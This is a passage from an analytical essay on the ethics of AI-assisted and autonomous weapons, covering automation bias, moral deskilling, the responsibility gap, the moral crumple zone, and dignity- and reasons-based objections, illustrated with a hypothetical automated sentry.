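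People may also become worse at looking and deciding if software does most of it for them. The philosopher Shannon Vallor called this *moral deskilling* in a 2015 article. Her argument, as Dobos and colleagues summarise it, starts from Aristotle's view that ethical judgment is a skill. People learn by practice to notice what matters in a situation, weigh it, reach a decision and act on it. If they leave these decisions to a machine, they get less practice and their ability gradually declines. They then depend on the machine even in situations it was never designed for.

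The argument is serious for anyone who accepts Chapa's case for drone crews, because he values their practical wisdom. It also applies beyond the battlefield, since soldiers take their moral habits home. But its conclusion is a prediction about what happens to people over years. None of the experiments with cadets and soldiers tested that prediction, and most recorded a few choices in a single session.

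The nearest evidence comes from outside the military. In one of the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making the same kinds of errors after the researchers took it away, and they did not improve as they continued without it. This shows that people can pick up lasting bad habits from a machine, but the participants had learned a wrong rule for sorting images rather than lost a moral skill through disuse.

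A proper test of whether decision-support software weakens moral judgment would follow two groups of officers for several years, one with the software and one without, and periodically give both the same difficult cases with the software switched off. If judgment did decline among those who used the software, training might be a simple remedy. Most officers in peacetime never decide whether to kill anyone, and armed forces rely on exercises to prepare them. If moral judgment is a skill, officers can practise it in a simulator, though the exercises would have to include cases where the right decision is to refuse.

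### Remedies

Training is the most popular remedy but has the least direct evidence. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the West Point results suggest that training could reduce automation bias. But the study did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. West Point selects its students, and they differed from the public in other ways. Within the two samples, knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. An academy could find out whether training works by teaching half of a class about automation bias and testing everyone before the other half takes the course.

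Telling people how reliable a system is changes their behaviour, as the cadets' response to the well-tested adviser shows, but it does not necessarily improve their decisions. The cadets' response was sensible, but it could not make them more accurate because the well-tested adviser in that experiment was wrong as often as the untested one. A general description of testing is also much cruder than an uncertainty estimate for each target. The Australian experiment suggests that bluntly warning people that labels may be wrong can lead them to disregard correct ones.

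More detailed information removed the Israeli participants' preference for human analysts. That helps if the system deserves more trust than it gets, but it would do harm if the details made a bad recommendation look convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that overly simple or overly demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best made users check the output.

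Forced delay is one way to do this. Holbrook and colleagues point to an experiment by Zana Buçinca and others in which such "cognitive forcing" reduced excessive trust in an AI that helped people plan healthy meals. A targeting system could make officers think for a set time before it showed a recommendation, or show one only on request. A set delay alone may not help much, because Holbrook's own participants had to commit to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still gave way when it disagreed. The study had no group that heard the robot first, so it is unclear whether committing first made participants give way less often.

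A delay also has to fit the task. It could have helped the staff who approved the Minab school as a target, since a building cannot move. It would be dangerous for a ship's crew under missile attack, even though a few more seconds might have saved the Tornado. Delays also take up the supervisor's time. If each of the ten drones needs 30 seconds of enforced thought on top of 30 seconds of attention, one person can supervise only five.

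## Who is responsible when a machine shares the decision

A supervisor who has too little time to monitor ten drones will eventually let one of them attack the wrong people. The supervisor may have been looking at another screen, the commander may have relied on good test results, and the programmers may never have anticipated the situation. Philosophers use the term *responsibility gap* for cases in which a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible.

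### How the two gaps differ

A wide judgment gap need not create a responsibility gap. Suppose an officer sends a drone with no data link to hunt for trucks along a road for three hours, even though his staff have told him that refugees will be driving there. The drone destroys a truck full of refugees. The officer is plainly responsible, although he made the last human judgment hours before the attack and nobody saw the truck.

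A strike can hit the wrong target without anyone being to blame, even when no AI is involved and the crew's judgment is only seconds old. In a hypothetical case, a Reaper crew watches a gunman alone in a field, identifies him correctly and fires. Two seconds before impact, a steering fin snaps because of a flaw that no inspection could have found, and the missile hits a farmhouse. The crew could see the target clearly, and they, the manufacturer and the inspectors all did their jobs properly.

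The two gaps are still related, because people who judge early and see little will often lack the knowledge that would make it fair to blame them. Autonomy could therefore widen both gaps.

### Where the argument comes from

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the term and is mostly about civilian machines such as lifts and diagnostic software. Matthias holds that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have alternatives to choose from. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer describes in the manual how it will behave. An operator who uses it as described takes over both control and responsibility. If the machine does not behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible.

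Machines that learn disturb this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, notes how hard each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. If it drives into a hole, the operator did not steer it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on data it gathered after landing. A machine that learns by trial and error must make some errors to improve, so its makers cannot promise to remove them all. Matthias thinks society depends too much on such machines to give them up, and therefore needs new ways of dealing with the gap in responsibility.

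Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war and reaches a stricter conclusion. His example is an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft made no targeting error. It had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes. Sparrow's argument has five steps:

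1. A war can be fought justly only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. It would be unfair to blame the programmers for what an autonomous weapon chose to do.
3. It would be unfair to blame the commander who sent it.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
5. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow argues that respect for the enemy requires someone to be responsible for killing them. Killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin, he says, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He adds the practical point that courts cannot deter war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible.

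He excuses the programmers unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, and a truly autonomous machine can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares them to parents whose children have left home. He thinks the commander's position is similar if the machine really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders influence its actions without determining them.

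Sparrow thinks a machine can be responsible only if it can be punished, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but this would not count as punishment unless the robot's suffering could move people as human suffering does. A robot like that would be a moral person, and losing it would be as grave as losing a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending robots to war. Cogley takes the opposing view on punishment in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*. But no weapon now in use comes close to meeting Sparrow's conditions, so his claim that the machine cannot be responsible holds for the weapons discussed here.

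Sparrow's other claims are more doubtful when applied to current weapons. He writes that these resemble long-range artillery, whose commander is responsible when a shell lands in the wrong place. A drone that mistakes a hospital's fuel tanker for a military one has no reasons of its own for attacking it. Matthias's version of the argument fits such a drone better, because it requires only that people could not predict what the machine would do.

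### Commanders who knowingly run a risk

The most common reply is that commanders are responsible for the risks they choose to take. In a 2019 article, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, but maintains that a commander has enough control over an autonomous weapon to be responsible for the harm it does.

An officer who launches 200 drones, knowing that each has a 1 per cent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle, should expect about two such attacks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. He can hardly claim afterwards that he didn't know the risk, even though he couldn't predict which drone would make the error.

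In a footnote, Matthias rejects this kind of answer, because knowing how often a machine performs well does not rule out a particular error. But artillery officers also know only how widely their shells tend to scatter, and Sparrow accepts that they are responsible for where the shells land. To excuse the drones' commander but not the artillery officer, Sparrow has to show that a machine's choice of target differs morally from a shell's drift in the wind.

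Sparrow compares intelligent weapons to child soldiers. Children make real choices, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them, but they are too young to be responsible for what they do. Sparrow thinks that intelligent weapons will occupy the same middle ground. The comparison supports his view that an agent can have some autonomy without being responsible, but it does little to excuse the commander. Pfaff (2020), in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, reports that the legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu draws the opposite lesson from child soldiers. International law makes it a crime to bring children onto the battlefield, however they behave once there, and Liu would treat those who deploy autonomous weapons in the same way. Even if deploying such weapons is not always criminal, the case of child soldiers shows that an adult can be responsible for putting someone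 who is not responsible in a position to kill.

This reply works only for risks the commander knew or should have known about. If the testers tried the drone only in forests and reported an error rate of one in a thousand, a commander who followed their advice in a desert may have done nothing wrong. Blame may then belong to the testers, or to the officials who accepted such limited tests.

Answering for a decision is also different from deserving blame for it. Matthias mentions that responsibility can mean that a person should be able to explain what they intended and believed, or that it is right to resent or praise them. A commander who took a justified risk can give the explanation without deserving resentment. The explanation may be enough for Sparrow's grieving relatives, who want to know who made the decision and why, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks that someone must be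 to blame for every wrongful death.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

If it is hard to find a responsible person afterwards, an armed force could appoint one beforehand. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, but think he overlooked what they call "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, considers a related arrangement for operations that unfold much faster or much more slowly than people can follow. People would authorise a system's future actions through a kind of contract.

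Consent removes much of the unfairness to the officer that worried Sparrow. It also encourages care, because a general who will lose her career over a massacre is likely to insist on better tests. But consent does not make her guilty of what the machine does. If she understands little about the weapon and signs for a month of attacks, she can accept the punishment for bombing surrendering soldiers but cannot tell their families why it happened. A junior officer whose superior orders him to sign has not really consented.

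An advance directive is more convincing when it is specific. If an officer authorises attacks on armoured vehicles inside a marked area for 20 minutes, and explains why she expects no civilians there, others can later examine her judgment. Her directive is then much like an ordinary order, and she is responsible because of what she decided rather than because she signed. An open-ended agreement to accept responsibility is most useful for deciding who should pay compensation or lose command, where fairness depends less on personal guilt.

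### Accidents for which nobody is to blame

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, thinks critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard that human warfare does not meet. *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) argues that such weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers do. War already includes deaths for which no individual is criminally responsible, such as when a reliable missile malfunctions or a soldier attacks a civilian vehicle that he honestly believes is a tank. For Heller, an accountability gap created by machines matters only if it is "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers".

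It is unclear whether "larger" should refer to the number of wrongful deaths for which nobody is to blame or to their share of all wrongful deaths. Suppose that soldiers wrongly kill 100 civilians in a campaign and that nobody is to blame for 60 of the deaths. Autonomous weapons in the same campaign would wrongly kill 50, with nobody to blame for 45. With the machines, the number of deaths for which nobody is to blame falls from 60 to 45, but the share rises from 60 to 90 per cent. Heller expects machines to misidentify fewer targets, which suggests that he cares about the number of deaths. Sparrow's requirement is about what is typical of a weapon, so he could still object to the machines even though they saved 50 lives.

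In a 2025 reply published by the *Harvard National Security Journal*, Marta Bo, a researcher in international law, accepts that there is a gap now but denies that it is inevitable. She attributes it partly to laws aimed mainly at intended harm, a lack of political will and a belief that some mistakes are bound to happen. She quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can feel blameless. The specialist who estimated civilian deaths thinks the commander pushed for an unrealistic figure, while the commander thinks he acted on good information. The 2021 Kabul strike fits this description well because the inspector general found a failure of the whole process but no violation of the law of war.

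Bo also doubts that anyone can compare human errors with machine errors. People choose and label the training data, and software then influences what people decide, so a wrongful strike may result from several linked mistakes. Armed forces also publish little about their own mistakes, which leaves no clear benchmark for human error. Heller's response, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), points to psychological research on decisions under stress and statistics on soldiers' shooting accuracy. Heller also argues that a state that wants to use an autonomous weapon must prove that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers in that kind of combat.

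If the state bears the burden of proof, missing statistics count against using the weapon. Heller's argument then justifies less than it first appears to, though it still refutes the claim that a single death for which no one is to blame makes a weapon unacceptable.

Pfaff, who teaches ethics at the US Army War College, adds a reason to worry about deaths for which nobody *could* be responsible. Failing to punish a guilty person may damage the rules of war as much as having nobody to punish, because people stop following rules that nobody enforces. But an army can fix the first problem by removing whatever is protecting the guilty person, and it is much less clear how to fix the second. Pfaff fears that armed forces would then have a reason to use machines more often and to blame them even when a person was at fault.

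### A gap that institutions choose

Lukas Filler, in his chapter for DKI APCSS, argues that any accountability gap results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". Someone decided to buy the weapon, someone decided how much testing was enough, and someone sent it into battle. If nobody could reliably predict what it would do there, it should not have been used. He divides responsibility by authority. Developers answer for design flaws they could have foreseen, operators for how they use the system in its context, commanders for authorising its use, and states for the laws and institutions around it.

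He compares the commander to a ship's captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently causes a collision. The navy still removes her, because a captain must build a crew that acts responsibly without her. Likewise, a commander cannot escape responsibility by handing the work to software.

Filler is largely right about how gaps arise. At Minab, for example, people had set up the separate databases that kept an analyst's note from the targeting staff. But his example of the captain supports a narrower conclusion than he draws. A navy can take away her command without showing that she was personally guilty, because command is a position of trust. A court would need to show much more to imprison her. His argument shows that armed forces can always arrange for someone to lose a job over a wrongful attack, but not that someone will always deserve punishment.

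Dividing responsibility can also leave each person with very little of it. An engineer may accept a small weakness in the software, a tester a short trial, and a commander a tight deadline. Each choice may be reasonable alone, but together they can lead to disaster. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (2024), a policy brief, treats every person and decision leading to an attack as a point where an armed force can apply accountability or fail to. This approach is useful, provided someone has a duty to check how the small risks add up.

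### The moral crumple zone

People can also hold the wrong person responsible. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, and so protects the system and its makers. This is usually the nearest operator, who may have had little control over what happened. Elish's work on aviation, quoted by Bo, describes how automated systems took over more and more of the flying while responsibility "remained focused on the figure of the pilot". Bo finds a similar tendency to blame the user in some accidents with self-driving cars.

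An analyst who spends only 20 seconds on each target, as one of +972's sources described doing in Gaza, risks becoming a moral crumple zone. Suppose he approves a man as a target who merely shares a militant's name, and an investigator later finds his approval in the log. He will appear to have made the decision, although a colonel set the pace, an engineer set the threshold, and neither gave him the file that would have revealed the mistake.

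Having a human in the loop can therefore make accountability look better than it is. Filler describes the same process among leaders. In what he calls a "moral car wash", they come to see violence as something a technical process authorised rather than as their own act. They can say they knew too little, while their subordinates take the blame.

The analyst may also be to blame. If the screen showed that the man was a paramedic and the analyst approved the strike anyway, he is responsible even though he had only 20 seconds. If he realised in his first hour that the checks were worthless and was free to say so, he shares the blame for taking part in a reckless procedure, even if he could not have detected this mistake. His share does not reduce the colonel's, since two people can both be fully to blame for the same death.

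### What has to be true before blame is fair

Matthias's conditions suggest that it is fair to blame people for a wrongful attack only if they had enough knowledge, enough time and the power to refuse. These conditions overlap with the four measures of the judgment gap but do not match them exactly.

Knowledge depends on what the person could see and how specifically someone chose the target. An officer who approved attacks on "fuel tankers on this road" can answer for that description, but he knew nothing about the particular tanker that was on its way to a hospital. Knowledge also becomes outdated as time passes after the last judgment.

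The person must understand the machine as well as the target. Pfaff describes software that some American units in Iraq used to pick the safest routes for convoys. Convoys had stopped using one of the most dangerous roads in the area, so the software found no recent attacks there and recommended it. An attack on that road then killed American soldiers. An officer who knew that the software counted attacks without allowing for traffic could have noticed the mistake. If he knew only that it ranked roads by safety, the blame would fall on whoever failed to explain it to him.

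The time a person has to think is different from the time between their judgment and its effect, and people who decide close to the effect can have little time to think. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had only about a minute to think, and their decision took effect almost at once. The people who set the software's criteria and trained crews to trust it had far longer to think.

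The power to refuse corresponds to the fourth measure. Soldiers must refuse plainly criminal orders even if they fear punishment, but that fear reduces their blame for approving a doubtful target when superiors have punished people for raising doubts.

In their post for the Lieber Institute, Jensen and Sharp propose that people who wrongly override an autonomous weapon should be responsible if the result is worse or unlawful. They exempt anyone whose decision was justifiable at the time. The exemption is essential, but it may not reassure an operator who expects investigators to compare his decision with the machine's. If an armed force investigates every override and few approvals, his safest course is to agree with the software. It would be better to examine mistaken approvals as closely as overrides.

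### Four kinds of responsibility

People who say that autonomy destroys responsibility may mean moral blame, criminal liability, command responsibility or state responsibility, and autonomy affects each of these differently.

*Moral blame* depends on what people knew and could do, and does not have to meet the formal requirements of a court. Autonomy often weakens the case against the operator and strengthens the case against those who designed, tested and authorised the system. Some of the blame can still fall on no one when many people each make a small and reasonable choice.

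Criminal liability is the most vulnerable form of responsibility. A prosecutor generally has to prove that the accused committed a prohibited act, had the required state of mind and caused the harm. Bo explains how AI complicates all three. It may be unclear whether an attack that follows from a software failure counts as the commander's act. War crimes in the conduct of fighting have tended to require direct intent, which is absent if an officer sincerely expected the weapon to spare civilians. And if nobody can explain how the program works, it may be impossible to trace what caused the harm.

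None of this protects an officer who deliberately sends a drone to kill civilians. The difficult cases involve unreasonable risk-taking or failure to supervise, and Bo expects the law to rely more on both as grounds for guilt. When she wrote in May 2025, no court had heard a prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled targeting system.

*Command responsibility* has a narrower meaning in criminal law than in Filler's example of the captain. In *AI Enabled Weapons*, Jenks and Roff (2022) describe it as liability for violations that a commander's subordinates foreseeably commit, even without evidence that the commander shared their guilty state of mind. They argue that the theory will have to change as AI enters weapon systems. The title of Spadaro's (2023) article, "A Weapon is No Subordinate", points to one difficulty. A drone cannot commit a crime, so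 there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. The same problem can arise with a human subordinate. If the hurried analyst honestly believed the man was a militant, the analyst may have committed no crime, in which case his superior cannot be liable for failing to prevent one.

According to the Lieber Institute's *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC*, what a commander did or failed to do is judged by the same standard whether or not AI was involved. But Jensen and Sharp think commanders cannot be responsible for an errant weapon that they had no means of turning off. This is too generous to a commander who had another weapon available and knew beforehand that this one had no off switch, because he still controlled whether to begin the attack.

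Autonomy affects *state responsibility* less than other forms of responsibility. A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, and the victims' government does not have to prove which officer was guilty. If an army sends a drone into a town, the attack is still the state's act, even if software chose the target. But some legal duties depend on what was reasonable, so a state whose officers took every feasible precaution may have broken no rule, even if the drone killed civilians.

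A state can still pay compensation when nobody has done wrong. Matthias notes that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance, and governments could do the same for the victims of autonomous weapons. Families would not have to wait for investigators to decide whether the analyst, the colonel or the engineer was responsible. But compensation must not replace finding out what happened, since an army that treats wrongful deaths as a routine expense has little reason to correct the software or slow the analysts down. A state can also leave the question of responsibility open, as the United States has so far done over Minab.

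## Whether it is wrong to let an algorithm choose whom to kill

Many people think it is wrong in itself to let software choose whom to kill, even if the weapon rarely made mistakes and a commander answered for all of them. Philosophers call such objections *deontological*, because they concern what people may do to one another as well as how much harm results. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins propose a test that a deontological objection must still count against a weapon that would win a just war with the fewest possible deaths among civilians, enemy soldiers and the army's own troops. An objection based on poor target recognition fails this test, since better software could fix the problem.

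### A sentry that makes half as many mistakes

Suppose an army guards an outpost on a country road with an automated gun. In one season, 1,000 civilians come near the wire, and so do five enemy soldiers who try to surrender with an unusual gesture, holding their rifles above their heads by the barrel. Human guards would have mistakenly shot 19 of the civilians and one of the soldiers. The gun shoots five civilians and all five soldiers. Its developers trained it to recognise empty raised hands and white flags as signs of surrender, and it classifies anyone else who approaches with a rifle as an attacker.

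The sentry therefore makes 10 fatal mistakes where the guards would have made 20. But it can only compare the man with its training examples, while a guard who had never seen a rifle held that way could still work out what it meant, because nobody can fire a rifle from that position.

*Jus in Bello* (2025), a book chapter on AI in combat, warns that the boundary between defensive and offensive uses can be crossed. A fixed gun that shoots only at people who approach it seems easy to justify, but the army could move the same gun forward to cover the enemy's line of retreat, where many more soldiers would be trying to surrender.

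### Dignity

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, bases the case for a ban on the rights to life and due process. In outline, he argues as follows:

1. Nobody may take a human life arbitrarily.
2. A killing is arbitrary unless a person has made an informed and considered decision about that use of force.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects and attacks someone, no person has made such a decision.
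4. Armed forces therefore may not let a weapon select and attack people by itself.

Asaro supports the second premise by comparing killing in war with a trial. Defendants are entitled to have people hear the arguments and ask whether the rule fits the case. He thinks a program that reached more accurate verdicts would not satisfy this right, because human judgment is part of justice. A commander may pass a decision to kill to a subordinate, who is also a responsible human being, but not to a machine. Asaro also thinks the person at the screen needs training, information and time to deliberate. An army can reduce its people to automatons by rushing them, but he does not think this justifies lowering the standard.

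Christof Heyns (2017), a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, writes of "death by algorithm", and Human Rights Watch objects that weapons that choose targets by algorithm reduce people to data points. But some of Heyns's strongest language is about police work. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the Red Cross committee's blog, quotes him as calling the use of unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". The setting matters because a police officer needs a reason to shoot a particular person, while a soldier may generally shoot people just because they are enemy soldiers.

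Artillery is therefore a serious problem for the argument. A gun crew shelling a wood doesn't consider any individual in it. Heller (2023) gives the example of "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers choose targets by location rather than by anything they know about the people there. If the second premise is true, much ordinary warfare has always violated human dignity. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, accepts that autonomous weapons violate dignity in several ways but concludes that they are not unique in this, and advises critics not to rely on dignity alone.

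Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply to Heller that a soldier who fires without knowing who is there still understands what it means to kill someone. That is true, but it replaces the original requirement with a weaker one, that someone understand killing in general, and the sentry's commander meets it. They also deny that programming a system whose exact targets nobody can know is the same as deciding to kill in the moment. The gun crew does not know its exact targets either, though it does know that it is firing at that wood now.

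Others have tried to explain how a robot differs from a shell. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, holds that just killing requires a relationship in which the attacker acknowledges what makes the target legitimate. He thinks a robot's choice of target intervenes in that relationship. Skerker and colleagues doubt that a robot could intervene in this way unless it were a full moral agent, in which case it could itself acknowledge the target's status.

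They prefer to start from a "martial contract". Soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked, as if by mutual agreement, but only for attacks by agents who can understand the value of a human life. A gunner is such an agent and a robot isn't, so a commander cannot transfer her permission to kill to a robot. This distinguishes the robot from the shell, but only if the robot, not the commander, does the targeting. The paper sets aside the difficulty that nobody signs such a contract and many soldiers are conscripts. Its main aim is to explain why so many people find killing by machine grotesque, and it leaves open whether the objection outweighs the lives a machine might save.

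The dignity argument implies that every killing by the sentry is equally wrong. It makes no distinction between a man who runs at the wire with a grenade and a man who holds up his rifle to surrender. Most people would be far more disturbed by the second death, because the man was surrendering and nobody was there to see it. A narrower principle, that someone should be in a position to notice when a person stops being a legitimate target, fits that reaction better. Bombing often violates this principle too, since a man in a bunker cannot surrender to an aircraft, but guards at an outpost could easily satisfy it.

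### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections that they think would survive great improvements in the technology. One of them concerns motives:

1. It is wrong to let something decide to kill a person if it cannot act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires beliefs, desires or similar attitudes, and machines have none.
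3. It is therefore wrong to let a machine decide to kill, even if it picks only legitimate targets.

Purves and colleagues support the first premise with human examples. Suppose a soldier joins a just war because he longs to kill members of an ethnic group, but he obeys every rule and shoots only enemy combatants. Most people would be uneasy about sending him, even though a decent soldier would have fired the same shots. A sociopath, who on one common view cannot appreciate moral reasons, is closer to the machine. Some sociopaths get into every army, but a policy of recruiting them in large numbers would be much worse than failing to screen out a few. Purves and colleagues think a policy of deploying autonomous weapons resembles the recruiting policy.

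The best reply is that the people who deploy the weapon can have the right reasons. We don't require a sniper's bullet to have good motives. Purves and colleagues would answer that a bullet chooses nothing, whereas an autonomous weapon chooses whom to kill. They accept the odd implication that a landmine able to tell soldiers from children would face a moral objection that an ordinary mine does not, because only the improved mine would choose. They add that the improved mine might still be better on balance, since sparing children could outweigh their objection.

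Another reply is that a machine cannot act for bad reasons because it has no reasons at all. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that this makes it preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right reason. Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped write the 2015 paper, concede that the objection would favour replacing soldiers if most of them acted from evil motives. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also concludes that the argument is unsound.

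The sentry's commander wants to stop armed attackers, which is a good reason for shooting the man with the grenade but not for shooting the five who surrender. Her motives aren't what makes those five killings wrong, since a guard with excellent motives who misread the raised rifles would have killed the same men just as wrongly. The argument from reasons therefore reveals little that is wrong with the sentry beyond what a count of its mistakes would show.

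### Whether anyone can write the rules

The other objection in the 2015 paper, which many critics share in some form, concerns moral judgment itself:

1. Deciding whom to kill requires moral judgment.
2. Nobody can write moral judgment down as a complete set of rules.
3. A machine can only apply rules that someone has written.
4. A machine therefore cannot make these decisions as a person should.

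Purves and colleagues support the second premise by citing followers of Kant, who based morality on duty, and of John Stuart Mill, who judged actions by their consequences. These rival schools both accept that people need judgment to apply moral rules, however good the rules are.

Asaro finds the same need in the law of war. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Red Cross guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause enough harm, causes that harm directly, and its purpose is to help one side against the other. People who defend themselves against violence that the law of war prohibits generally do not meet the last condition. So a farmer who fires from his window at a soldier attacking his family may keep his protection, while a neighbour who fires the same kind of rifle to help the insurgents loses it, even though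 the two scenes might look nearly identical to a camera on the street.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software that would translate the law of war and a mission's rules of engagement into constraints and block any action that broke them. This could work well for some prohibitions, such as a ban on firing into a marked hospital compound. It would help much less with the farmer, because someone must decide what he is doing before any rule about direct participation can apply.

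Machine learning undermines the third premise. A neural network learns to recognise a surrender from thousands of examples that people have labelled, not from written rules. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs match the labels. Nobody could state the result as a set of principles, so even if moral judgment can't be written as principles, a network might still learn it from examples, as people largely do.

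But the network learns to reproduce the labels. If the people who labelled the examples were too quick to call armed men hostile, the network will make the same mistake. In an unfamiliar case, its output depends on which examples the case resembles, and the resemblance may have nothing to do with what matters morally. For example, a man holding his rifle by the barrel resembles the riflemen in the sentry's training data more than he resembles the men with empty hands.

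Heller writes that recognising surrender involves "little more than object recognition". Schwarz and Renic think this is far too simple, and they criticise his evidence that machines recognise things well. One figure, 94.78 per cent accuracy, comes from a technology company's own material. Another, "nearly 95%", comes from a promotional video for a scanner that looks for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. They also cite research finding that available footage of violence is too limited to train a network to recognise it properly. Their criticism of the evidence is convincing, though it doesn't settle what better systems could do.

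Developers can partly test whether a network has learned more than to imitate past judgments by leaving some forms of surrender out of the training data and checking whether the network recognises them. If it recognised many unfamiliar forms, it would have learned something more general than a list of gestures. The sentry fails this test, but a larger model trained on thousands of accounts of war might pass.

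Some critics would say that even a machine that chose correctly was only imitating moral judgment. Enemark holds that AI is inherently incapable of moral decisions and cannot replicate human judgment, which draws on lived experience. In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) argues that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents because their coding restricts them. They may be right about what a machine is, but a soldier holding his rifle over his head needs only to be recognised as surrendering, and a reliable imitation of human judgment would be enough to save him.

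Judgment also has to improve after a mistake. Cogley argues that robots useful in war would need to respond appropriately to blame, since they will sometimes be wrong. An engineer who retrained the sentry on recordings of the five deaths would probably teach it to recognise a rifle held by the barrel. But the sentry might still kill the next person who made an unfamiliar gesture, whereas a guard who understood the first mistake would watch for similar ones.

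### The duty to use the better weapon

The sentry saves ten lives overall, and its supporters can ask what would justify giving them up:

1. An army must not expose civilians or its own soldiers to risks it could avoid while achieving the same just aim.
2. Some autonomous weapons will kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, and will keep soldiers out of danger.
3. The army must therefore use those weapons unless it has a good enough reason not to.

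Arkin has done the most to defend the second premise. According to Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, he promises that robots will behave better than the average soldier, not that they will be morally perfect. He bases his view of soldiers mainly on a US Army medical survey from the Iraq war, in which troops admitted to war crimes, described others that nobody had reported, and often did not know what a war crime was. Arkin also points out that a robot can sacrifice itself. An army can therefore let it wait to find out whether a stranger is carrying a bomb, when a frightened guard might shoot.

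The first premise draws on a principle from Bradley Strawser's 2010 article on remotely piloted drones. He argued that people who give orders should not expose those who carry them out to lethal risk unless the risk helps to achieve the goal. Strawser later co-wrote the 2015 paper on reasons, which notes that the principle could also support a duty to use autonomous weapons. But the principle applies only if the safer method does not "violate the demands of justice" or "make the world worse". Anyone who thinks it unjust to let a machine choose whom to kill can therefore argue that the principle does not apply to autonomous weapons.

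*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that any objection to these weapons has to outweigh the strong moral reasons for them. At the outpost, an objection would have to outweigh the lives of the 14 civilians whom the guards would have shot but the sentry would not. Most of the objections considered so far look weak by comparison.

But the sentry's advantage depends on who comes down the road. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that critics of autonomous weapons wrongly treat reliability as a simple measure, and defenders of the weapons can make the same mistake. Suppose the enemy army begins to collapse and 25 soldiers surrender with their rifles over their heads, instead of five. The guards, who shoot one in five of these soldiers, would wrongly kill 24 people in all, and the sentry would wrongly kill 30. With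 *s* such surrenders, the guards wrongly kill 19 + 0.2*s* people and the sentry 5 + *s*, so the sentry does worse once there are 18 or more. Its developers may have measured its error rate correctly and still not know that it has risen.

The comparison also leaves out the option of using the software to advise soldiers. Asaro argues that an army can do this if a machine distinguishes civilians from combatants better than people do. Remote control already takes soldiers out of immediate danger, which removes much of the fear that leads to mistakes. Suppose a guard in a bunker watches through the sentry's camera and must approve each shot. Suppose also that he rejects four in five of the proposed shots at surrendering soldiers but never notices the software's mistakes about civilians.

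| Who decides whether to fire | Civilians wrongly shot | All people wrongly shot, with 5 unusual surrenders | All people wrongly shot, with 25 unusual surrenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards without the software | 19 | 20 | 24 |
| Sentry alone | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Guard who approves the sentry's targets | 5 | 6 | 10 |

The guard with the software does best in both situations. If he deferred to the machine more and caught only half of its mistakes about surrender, he would still do better than the sentry alone. But he needs time. Schwarz and Renic cite a report that people using American targeting software could approve up to 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds, and a guard working at that pace would add little. Some attacks, such as an incoming missile, leave no time for approval, and Asaro thinks exemptions for missile defences could be debated as part of a treaty.

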